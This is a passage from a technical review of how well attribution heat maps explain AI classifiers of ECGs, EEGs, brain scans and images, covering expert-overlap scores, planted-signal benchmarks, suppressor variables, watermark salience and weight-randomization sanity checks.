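Most published evidence consists of a few example traces, which researchers can choose because they look right. *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions* (2026) describes such cherry-picking as a weakness of research on heart traces. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues instead measured how much heat maps overlapped with stretches that experts had marked.

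Researchers trained a network to separate normal from abnormal ECGs, using 8,000 recordings from PTB-XL. Two experts then marked the important stretches in 20 other recordings, half of them normal, without seeing the diagnoses or the network's predictions. The Dice score measures the overlap between an expert's marking and the heat map's. It is twice the length they share, divided by the sum of their lengths. If an expert marks 100 milliseconds, the map marks 60, and they share 40, the score is 80/160, or 0.5.

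Dobiczek and colleagues also tested CineECG, which turns the 12 leads into a path through a three-dimensional heart. They coloured each point on the path by the sum of the attributions from all 12 leads at that moment. The experts had marked this display separately from the ordinary trace. The rank correlation in the table compares the heat with the experts' markings without a cut-off.

| Attribution method | Dice, CineECG | Rank correlation, CineECG | Dice, 12 leads | Rank correlation, 12 leads |
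|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.46 | below 0.01 | 0.42 | below 0.01 |

Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP average the network's gradients between a reference signal and the recording. LIME and Kernel SHAP alter the recording many times and fit a simple model to the changes in the output. The Dice score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Dobiczek and colleagues conclude from this that the CineECG display filters out noise and locates disease better.

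The results for LIME and Kernel SHAP make this gain look smaller. Their heat was almost unrelated to the experts' markings, yet they scored 0.42 on the ordinary trace and 0.46 on CineECG. A map that marked the entire recording would get these scores if the experts had marked 27% and 30% of it. Integrated gradients, with scores of 0.47 and 0.56, therefore scored only about 0.05 higher than an uninformative map on the ordinary trace and 0.10 higher on CineECG. Nearly half of its improvement on CineECG may come from differences in how the experts marked the two displays.

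Dobiczek and colleagues also chose the processing steps and cut-offs that gave the highest Dice on the same 20 recordings, so the scores would probably be lower on new ones. For CineECG, the average Dice was 0.50 when the network's prediction agreed with the diagnosis and 0.57 when it didn't. They take this as a sign that the map can find the disease even when the network is wrong. But a faithful map of a wrong prediction should show what led to the error, which need not be the part an expert would mark.

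Another way to measure a match is to add up the heat on each wave. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that 61.4% of the attribution fell on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave and 14.2% on the T wave. These are averages over correctly classified recordings with different rhythms, so they can't show whether the P wave received more heat in the disorders that change it.

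### Signs that a location cannot express

Atrial fibrillation removes the P waves and makes the gaps between beats irregular. In *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish traces with atrial fibrillation from normal ones. It was 98% to 99% accurate on two datasets. They report that in the fibrillation traces, Grad-CAM consistently marked where the P wave should be. In normal traces, the heat spread over the P wave, QRS complex and T wave.

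Some attribution methods could hardly produce such a map. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the recording and the reference signal. If the reference is a flat line, any flat stretch of the recording gets a value close to zero, however important it is. Dobiczek and colleagues saw similar gaps in their maps where the recording crossed zero, although they attribute the gaps to vanishing gradients. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by activations inside the network, which can be high even where the recording is flat.

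The maps of Li and colleagues are consistent with a network that detects missing P waves, but they don't prove that it does. The stretch where a P wave would normally appear also contains the small, irregular waves that fibrillation produces, and a map cell there may draw on the neighbouring beats and respond to the gap between them. A stronger test would add artificial P waves to a trace with fibrillation and measure how far the fibrillation score falls, then separately make the gaps between beats equal and measure the score again.

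The network's design adds further doubt. Its last feature map divides ten seconds into 157 cells of 64 milliseconds each, which is fine enough to separate the P wave from the QRS complex. But a recurrent layer then reads the cells in sequence, so Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to give exact contributions. A separate branch of the network analyses the frequencies in the signal, and a map over the trace cannot show what that branch contributes. Li and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one figure and report no overlap score. The normal trace also gives their interpretation little support, because if the network relied mainly on the P wave, the P waves in a normal trace should have stood out as evidence for "normal".

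An overly long interval is even harder to mark. In first-degree heart block, the P wave and the QRS complex can both look normal, and the sign is the distance between them. Suppose a network's score is the PR interval minus 200 milliseconds, so a patient with a 240-millisecond interval scores 40. Moving the P wave 10 milliseconds earlier or the QRS complex 10 milliseconds later raises the score to 50. Heat on the P wave, on the QRS complex or on the stretch between them would be equally reasonable. None of these maps would show that the interval is too long rather than too short.

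*Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods for heart traces, raises the same problem with the T wave. Heat on that wave could reflect its height, its shape, or the QT interval, which ends with the T wave.

An irregular rhythm has no single location on an ECG because it consists of variation in the time between beats. If successive beats are 600, 950, 700 and 880 milliseconds apart, each beat may still look normal. A heat map that marks every QRS complex equally could be faithful to a network that uses the time between beats, but a network that uses the shape of each complex could produce the same map.

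Sometimes the input leaves out the sign of disease. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) cut their recordings into single beats of 0.6 seconds. An atrial premature beat comes too early, which is hard to recognize without seeing the previous beats. The network found 95% of these beats, but only 52% of the beats it labelled premature really were. The heat maps for premature beats did not consistently match the clinical sign. Those for paced beats and conduction blocks, which change the beat's shape, usually did. Beck and John call these matches suggestive because no trained medical professional had checked them.

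### What doctors made of the maps

Beck and John asked five clinicians to choose between a heat map over the trace and a counterfactual explanation. The counterfactual showed the abnormal trace beside a version changed just enough for the network to classify it as normal, together with an average trace for the predicted disorder. All five preferred the heat map because it clearly marked the relevant parts, and several said that the counterfactual was unclear and its waveform unrealistic. The survey compared one example picture of each and did not test whether either helped the clinicians recognize a wrong prediction.

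Doctors had reacted differently in an earlier study with real heat maps. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, trained a network to predict a patient's sex, which doctors can't read from a heart trace. The network was right for 74% of the test recordings. Its last convolutional layer had only five positions for ten seconds of signal, so they computed Grad-CAM one layer earlier. Two physicians, neither described as a cardiologist, had expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex. They found no feature of the waveform that consistently matched the highlighted areas, and their confidence in the network fell.

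By contrast, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) had used Grad-CAM for the same task in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* and identified the downslope of the R wave, the tall peak of the QRS complex. Storås and colleagues suggest that their own maps spread the heat over many beats because they used ten-second recordings, and that an averaged beat might have given clearer maps.

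Differences between the trained networks may also explain the disagreement. *Signal or noise?* reports that attribution maps from networks that differed only in their random training seed had an average correlation of just 0.52. Even for a normal heart rhythm, it was 0.57. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and use different features, so a pattern in one network's maps may not be a general fact about the heart.

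In the study by Storås and colleagues, 93.3% of the maps for women were mostly dark blue, compared with 60% of the maps for men. The physicians thought that the network had learned male patterns and predicted "female" when it found none. Grad-CAM's ReLU could produce the same result if the network had a single score that rose for men, because evidence for "female" would then be negative and the ReLU would remove it.

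According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, usability studies suggest that clinicians find such heat maps "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, which seldom changes treatment. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that this reassurance can lead doctors to accept a wrong classification because it comes with an appealing picture.

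### Describing the shape instead of the place

van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, argue that heat maps invite confirmation bias. A doctor who sees heat on the QRS complex may assume that the network used the feature that the doctor would have used. Their alternative, FactorECG, describes the shape of a heartbeat with a small set of numbers.

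Van de Leur and colleagues trained a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, called factors, and rebuilds the input from them. They used 1.14 million ECG recordings, each reduced to a median beat, a typical beat calculated from the whole recording. The network used 21 of the 32 available factors. To find out what each factor meant, they varied its value from −5 to 5 while keeping the others at zero, and drew the resulting beats. Simpler statistical models then used the factors to make a diagnosis. The researchers found that a raised ST segment was an important predictor of weak pumping by the heart, which might make the model less reliable in the general population.

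FactorECG came close to the performance of conventional networks. Its AUROC for standard diagnoses was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the conventional networks. The corresponding figures were 0.90 and 0.91 for weak pumping, and 0.76 and 0.75 for death within a year. But the factors described some beats less well than others. The correlation between original beats and those rebuilt from the factors averaged 0.90, but was only 0.62 to 0.70 for ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) and for ST elevation that suggested a heart attack.

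Yamaguchi (2022) objected to the method in *The explainability of the latent variables is limited*, arguing that the factors explain only how the model synthesizes a trace. Van De Leur, Hassink and Van Es (2022) defended their approach as an improvement on heat maps in *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods*. Yamaguchi's objection is strong for the predictions of weak pumping and death, because FactorECG made them with a large set of decision trees that itself needed an attribution method to explain it.

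Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, measured the loss from each step towards a simpler explanation. Their auto-encoder used 80 factors.

| Model | Average error for age (years) | AUROC for sex | AUROC for death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on ten seconds of signal | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
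| Network on the median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Network on the factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model on the factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Only the linear model lets a reader see directly how each factor changed the prediction, and it had the largest errors. Van de Leur and colleagues found almost no loss in performance, partly because their conventional networks also received only median beats and because decision trees can combine factors in more complex ways than a linear model can.

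Factors can show some signs that a heat map cannot. Patlatzoglou and colleagues linked older age to longer PR intervals, and male sex to taller T waves and larger QRS complexes in the front chest leads. But a median beat discards the variation between beats, so factors derived from it cannot show an irregular rhythm.

*Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) proposes generating altered traces to show how changes in waveform or rhythm affect a network's output. The networks tested include some that estimate the PR interval and the time between beats. An altered trace can show directly that an interval has lengthened, but it may confuse doctors if the waveform looks unrealistic, as the counterfactual in Beck and John's survey did.

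## Simulated brain signals and synthetic images whose right answer is known

An expert's marking shows where a sign of disease lies, but the network may have used something else. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by creating data in which only one feature separates the classes, training a network on it, and measuring how much of the heatmap's intensity falls on that feature. If the network performs better than chance, it must have used at least part of the feature.

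In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail and colleagues tested attribution methods on artificial time series. They also proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which scores each time step and then each variable within the important steps. Rescaling improved the maps for most methods and network types, but not for Gradient SHAP or for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reused the benchmark's ten datasets. Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP did best on a convolutional network, while transformers had the worst maps, so a method's score depends partly on the network it explains.

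### A planted signal in a simulated EEG

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a real recording, nobody knows exactly when and where the informative signal occurred. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, therefore simulated one-second recordings with 250 time points and 62 electrodes. They built each recording in four steps:

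1. Choose a source at a realistic position inside a model of the head.
2. Give the source a signal, either a single deflection or a short burst of oscillation.
3. Calculate how strongly the signal reaches each electrode through the brain, skull and scalp.
4. Add noise from randomly placed sources and from the electrodes.

The signal had 45% of the power of the noise in the clearest recordings and 0.5% in the faintest. The researchers trained separate convolutional networks for three tasks.

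| Task | Difference between the classes | Guessing (%) | Accuracy, clearest signal (%) | Accuracy, faintest signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Deflection at 60, 500 or 900 ms (two classes share 500 ms but have different sources) | 25 | 99.5 | 73.7 |
| Frequency | Burst at 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 Hz | 25 | 98.0 | 42.0 |
| Place | Source in the left or right half of the brain | 50 | 99.0 | 71.7 |

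They then compared twelve attribution methods. For time and frequency, the score was the share of the total heat that fell inside the planted signal's time window. Every electrode picks up some of the signal, so for place they compared the pattern of heat across the electrodes with the true pattern.

| Task | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Time | DeepLift, then LRP and input × gradient | Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM |
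| Frequency | DeepLift, then LRP and input × gradient | Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM, LayerCAM |
| Place | Grad-CAM and Score-CAM | Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Guided Grad-CAM |

DeepLift compares the network's output for a recording with its output for a reference, here a recording of zeros, and divides the difference among the inputs. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives to compute the weights. LRP and input × gradient are nearly the same method here, so their similar results are not independent evidence.

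Grad-CAM locates signals poorly in time because of the network's design. Four pooling steps leave one cell for every 16 time points, or 64 milliseconds, but the earliest deflection lasted only about 50 milliseconds. Each cell also depends on roughly 560 milliseconds of signal. LayerCAM, which the researchers computed at every layer, located the deflection better than Grad-CAM.

The network's design also explains why Grad-CAM did well at locating the signal among the electrodes. The network's filters slide along time and treat each electrode separately until one layer combines all 62, so the feature maps before that layer keep a column for each electrode. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that many EEG networks combine the electrodes in an early layer. Grad-CAM can't separate the electrodes after that layer, just as it can't separate ECG leads that enter a network as channels.

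Grad-CAM's score for location dropped sharply with the faintest signals. On those signals the network was right only 72% of the time, so some of the drop may reflect what the network had failed to learn. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLift or LRP for general use, partly because of separate tests with randomized networks.

The high scores on the frequency task are less impressive than they look. The burst filled about half of each recording, so a map with equal heat everywhere would score around 0.5, compared with only 0.05 to 0.1 in the time task. The frequency score depends on heat being at the right time, although the four classes differed only in frequency, so a method could get a perfect score without indicating which frequency band the network had used.

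### Why a map over time cannot show a frequency

Frequency depends on how successive voltages vary, so a single voltage has none. Suppose a slow trace has the values 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and a fast one has 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. A network computes each class score by multiplying the trace by that class's pattern point by point and adding the products. The slow trace scores 8 for "slow" and 0 for "fast", and the fast trace scores 0 for "slow" and 8 for "fast".

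Input × gradient multiplies the value at each point of a trace by its gradient. For each trace and its own class, the product is 1 at all eight points, so the two maps are identical even though the network distinguished the traces perfectly. The gradient alone still contains the frequency, because its sign changes with the pattern, but a map that shows only the strength at each moment discards the sign. Grad-CAM also loses the frequency, because it adds the feature maps for slow and fast patterns into one value per moment.

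One solution is to examine the filters, as Goerttler, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification* for two networks that recognize sleep stages. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to each trained filter in the first layer and averaged the strengths. In one of the networks, EEGNet, the filters are half a second long, so the result has one value for every 2 Hz. They compared the averaged strengths with how much each frequency in the data varied between sleep stages, relative to its variation within a stage.

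The filters' spectrum resembled the spectrum of useful information in the data up to 12 Hz, and in one dataset both peaked between 8 and 12 Hz. The two spectra differed at higher frequencies, although the filters had similar spectra in both datasets. Goerttler and colleagues suggest that the higher frequencies help the network represent the general shape of EEG waves.

This layer-wise explanation is not specific to any class or recording. It shows which frequencies the first layer can pass on, but later layers may ignore some of them. The comparison also uses few frequencies, and Goerttler and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their correlations unreliable.

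Another solution is to convert the recording to frequencies before it enters the network. Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026), in *Aggregating XAI-based explanations to identify spectral–spatial patterns*, trained a network on electrode-by-frequency grids from 35 people with Alzheimer's disease and 28 healthy people, and it reached a test accuracy of 95.8%. A heat map for this network has frequency along one axis, so it can mark a frequency band directly.

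The researchers averaged LIME maps over all samples in each class and interpreted them alongside the average input. The highlighted areas fitted the known slowing of the EEG in Alzheimer's disease, with more power at low frequencies and less at higher ones. The input doesn't preserve timing, but this matters little for resting recordings, which have no stimulus to time events against. Because these are real recordings with no known right answer, the match with earlier research makes the maps plausible but doesn't prove them faithful.

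*Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* describes the drawbacks of other approaches. Altering the data to see how the output changes can produce signals unlike any in the training data. Restricting each first-layer filter to one frequency band makes the filter easy to interpret but limits what the network can learn. The simulated bursts would be a good test for all of these methods if researchers scored the heat by frequency instead of time.

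### Known answers in real brain scans

Simulated signals may lack properties of real data that affect attribution methods. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, established the right answer without altering the images. They used about 45,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained three-dimensional ResNet-50 networks to predict measurements such as the volume of one brain structure. They first processed each measurement so that only the structure could provide information about it. When they removed the structure from the scans, the networks' predictive accuracy fell almost to zero, which confirms that the information was in that structure.

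Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse and often missed the structure. LRP's maps looked sharper, but with several versions of its rules they marked large areas unrelated to the measurement. SmoothGrad located the structures most reliably. The same problems appeared when the networks predicted combinations of measurements from several regions, or the total amount of white matter damage.

The coarse grid probably explains part of Grad-CAM's failure. If the three-dimensional network shrinks its maps as much as a standard ResNet-50 does, neighbouring cells are 32 voxels apart, or about three centimetres in a scan with one-millimetre voxels. Such a map could not outline a fold of the cortex even if its values were exact.

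On ImageNet photographs, the order was nearly reversed: LRP and Grad-CAM scored high and SmoothGrad scored lower. Siegel and colleagues conclude that methods designed for photographs, which have sharp edges and distinct objects, may not work on brain scans. But ImageNet has no planted answer, so a high score there shows only that the heatmap highlighted the object. The tests with known answers provide clearer evidence. LRP was among the best methods on simulated EEG but among the worst on brain scans, so a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

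### An input that helps without predicting the class

All these scores count heat outside the planted feature as an error. But an accurate network may need an input that, on its own, carries no information about the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs. Input 1 is a signal (1 for one class and −1 for the other) plus noise, and input 2 is the same noise. The best linear model subtracts input 2 from input 1, which leaves only the signal.

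| Class | Noise | Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Attribution to input 1 | Attribution to input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The attributions here are input × gradient, with gradients of 1 and −1. Input 2 takes the same values in both classes, so it can't predict the class by itself. But a model that classified by the sign of input 1 alone would get the second and third rows wrong. Statisticians call input 2 a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

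If the two inputs share only part of their noise, the best weights have the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative input gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and common forms of SHAP all attribute importance to it. A test that deletes inputs does the same. Setting input 2 to zero in the second row changes the output from −1 to 2, which reverses the decision.

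Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it corrects for age. A doctor who saw a high attribution for age might wrongly conclude that age was a risk factor, or reject a good model for using age.

Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the class. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing treatments. The Pattern method has this property in the two-input example because it measures the covariance between each input and the model's output. Over the four rows of the table, the covariance is 1 for input 1 and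 0 for input 2.

Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that testing inputs one at a time can miss those that are informative only in combination. If two inputs are each 1 or −1 at random and the class is their product, neither predicts the class alone, but together they determine it.

Martin and Haufe show that considering inputs together can also mislead. In their example, diabetes raises blood glucose by 40 units and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. A reading of 125 is then expected from either a healthy patient who ate 100 grams or a diabetic patient who ate nothing. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation of the same reading, and ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrate a negative association with the disease. A reader could wrongly conclude from those values that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and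 Haufe remove the effect by using knowledge of what causes what, which researchers often lack for the pixels of a scan.

### Two questions about the same attribution

Defenders can reply that these attributions are faithful to the model. The two-input model does subtract input 2, so an explanation that gave it zero would hide part of the calculation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right attribution depends on its purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know which entries affected the decision of the bank's model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the genes rather than one particular model, since many different models might fit the data equally well.

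The disagreement over input 2 becomes clearer when the questions are separate:

| Question | Answer for input 2 |
|---|---|
| Does it help predict the class by itself? | No |
| Does the output change if someone alters it and leaves input 1 alone? | Yes, by −1 for each unit |
| Does the output change if the noise itself changes? | No, because both inputs change together |

Haufe and colleagues want attributions to agree with the answer to the first question. People usually defend attribution as an answer to the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one common type of Shapley value this way, as the change in the prediction from setting an input to its baseline value. The third question shows why even "the model uses input 2" can be ambiguous, since the model uses that input to make its output independent of the noise.

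Chen and colleagues also tested Shapley values that account for correlations between inputs. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, these values ranked more of the 40 near the top than Shapley values that ignored the correlations. But Wilming and colleagues found that this adjustment doesn't solve the suppressor problem, since both types of Shapley value give input 2 a nonzero value.

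Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they object that people want to draw further conclusions from the result. This objection seems right for medical images. A faithful map could highlight an empty part of a scan because the network uses the brightness there to correct for exposure. The map alone doesn't show whether the network uses that area as evidence of disease or as a way to remove noise from the evidence elsewhere.

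How often this happens is unknown. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which added suppressors to artificial images, acknowledges that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

### A watermark that attracts heat whatever the network learned

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution depends on what a network has learned or on what stands out in the image. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and created three versions of the collection by adding a pale, translucent watermark to some of them:

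- In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the class.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it.
- In the third version, no photograph had it.

For each version, they trained 25 networks with three convolutional layers, using five divisions of the data and five random starts. The networks trained on confounded data had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar photographs but only 0.79 on balanced ones, which shows that they relied on the watermark. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

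Clark and colleagues then explained the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution per watermark pixel by the average over the whole image. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so if it receives a quarter of the total attribution, the ratio is about 2. The first three columns of numbers below give the average ratio for watermarked cats.

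| Attribution method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training | Variance explained by watermark in test image (%) | Variance explained by confounded or balanced training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 68 | 2 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 70 | 3 |
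| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 67 | 3 |

The last two columns compare only the confounded and balanced networks, on cats and dogs together. The watermark's presence in the test image explained most of the variation in the ratio, while its usefulness for predicting the class explained at most 3%. The highest ratios came from networks trained on images without watermarks. When Clark and colleagues included these networks in the comparison, training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation, so the maps depended on the network to some extent.

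This is strong evidence against using these maps alone to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label but have nothing to do with the disease. A person who saw the watermark highlighted would have little basis for deciding whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs.

This is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath, which would make those pixels suppressors. The watermark also disturbed the predictions of the networks trained without it, lowering their AUROC from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 on the balanced version. A faithful map should mark pixels that change the score, so some heat on the watermark may be correct in all three cases. Ignoring the sign also makes evidence for a class indistinguishable from evidence against it.

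Two controls add to the evidence that much of the heat comes from the image itself. The first was an edge filter that compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network. Its ratio for watermarked cats was 1.79, within the range of the attribution methods.

For the second control, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, the watermark area now received less heat when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. With deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule, the area still received more heat when the watermark was present.

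One likely reason is that integrated gradients gives no heat to a value equal to the reference, which is zero here, just as it gives none to a flat stretch of a heart trace. A white pixel can therefore receive heat when white is stored as 1 but not when it is stored as 0. The heat from these methods seems to depend more on the size of the stored number than on how much the watermark stands out to a viewer.

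A second experiment changed the brightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles. When brightness helped predict the class during training, the network's AUROC was 0.97 on similar photographs and 0.64 on balanced ones. Four of the five methods gave more importance to brightness in brighter photographs, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the change only in networks for which brightness had been informative.

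Clark and colleagues used only one basic network design in each experiment, kept the methods' default settings, and did not control how informative the rest of each photograph was. They also did not test Grad-CAM, which uses activations instead of pixel values. Strong edges can produce high activations too, but how much this affects Grad-CAM is unknown.

Clark and colleagues warn that an explanation method can appear correct on medical images for the wrong reason. Brain lesions on a scan and cancer cells under a microscope often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that highlights anything conspicuous would mark them even if the network had used something else. The brain-scan results of Siegel and colleagues fit this concern, since LRP did much better on the brain's large, high-contrast fluid spaces than on low-contrast structures.

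Planted features can create the same problem. An artificial lesion that is brighter than its surroundings favours methods that follow brightness, and a planted deflection in an EEG may favour methods that multiply by the voltage. Clark and colleagues therefore call for tests in which the informative feature blends into the background. Adding equally conspicuous features that carry no information would make the test even stricter, because a method could not score well just by marking whatever stands out.

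## Randomized weights and deleted pixels: two tests of whether a map reflects the network

Planted features give a known answer, but they require special data. Researchers can run two other tests on any trained network. In the first, they replace the network's weights with random numbers and check whether the heat map changes. In the second, they delete the pixels the map ranks highest and check whether the class score falls. Neither test needs an expert's outline, so both aim to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility.

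### Heat maps from a network that has learned nothing

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map which stays the same when the weights are randomized cannot help anyone find faults in the network. They ran two versions of this test on Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. In cascading randomization, they started at the output layer and randomized one layer after another until no trained weights were left. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

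"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained networks on shuffled labels until their predictions matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorized its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
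| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered heat |
| Input × gradient, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stayed marked |

Guided Grad-CAM also stayed almost the same when the weights became random.

For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the map values. It stayed high because a black background, like a flat stretch of a heart trace, gets a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the map of a digit always shows the digit's shape.

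Grad-CAM's result also depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, the structural similarity between its maps before and after randomization stayed about as high as for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

### Edges without training

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in an image without training. They show that even the plain gradient can act like an edge detector in a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a sum.

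Suppose the input is 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and the filter has the arbitrary weights 1, −3, 1. The filter's four positions give −1, 3, −9 and −5, and the ReLU leaves only the 3, so the score is 3. Small changes to the input affect the score only at the three points under the second position, so the gradient is 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0. It marks the step from 1 to 5 and is zero elsewhere, even though the filter is untrained. Other weights might give the flat stretches a nonzero gradient, but it would be constant along each stretch, so the step would still stand out.

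In a deep network, random weights scramble the plain gradient as it passes back through the layers. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients, which removes much of the cancellation. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that found guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, even in a network with random weights. Zheng and colleagues' proof about random networks supports this finding.

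### When the image contains only one object

A map can also stay the same after the weights are randomized because the correct map is the same for both networks. In a picture of a single digit, a random network responds to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this confounds the test, and that ImageNet has a similar problem because most of its photographs show one centred object.

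They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label came from whichever photograph belonged to a first group of five classes, so the other was irrelevant. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the fine-tuned one. The method also passed the test when the network had to recognize digits with the lower half missing or tell an added shape from a digit.

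This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It doesn't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed. The evidence is also limited to a small set of example maps, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that once the tasks are chosen carefully, the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

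### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly when the weights were randomized. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each photograph, the patches these methods had ranked highest mattered more to the prediction than those ranked highest by the gradient, input × gradient or integrated gradients.

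Part of the explanation lies in structural similarity, the measure Adebayo and colleagues used for some comparisons. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

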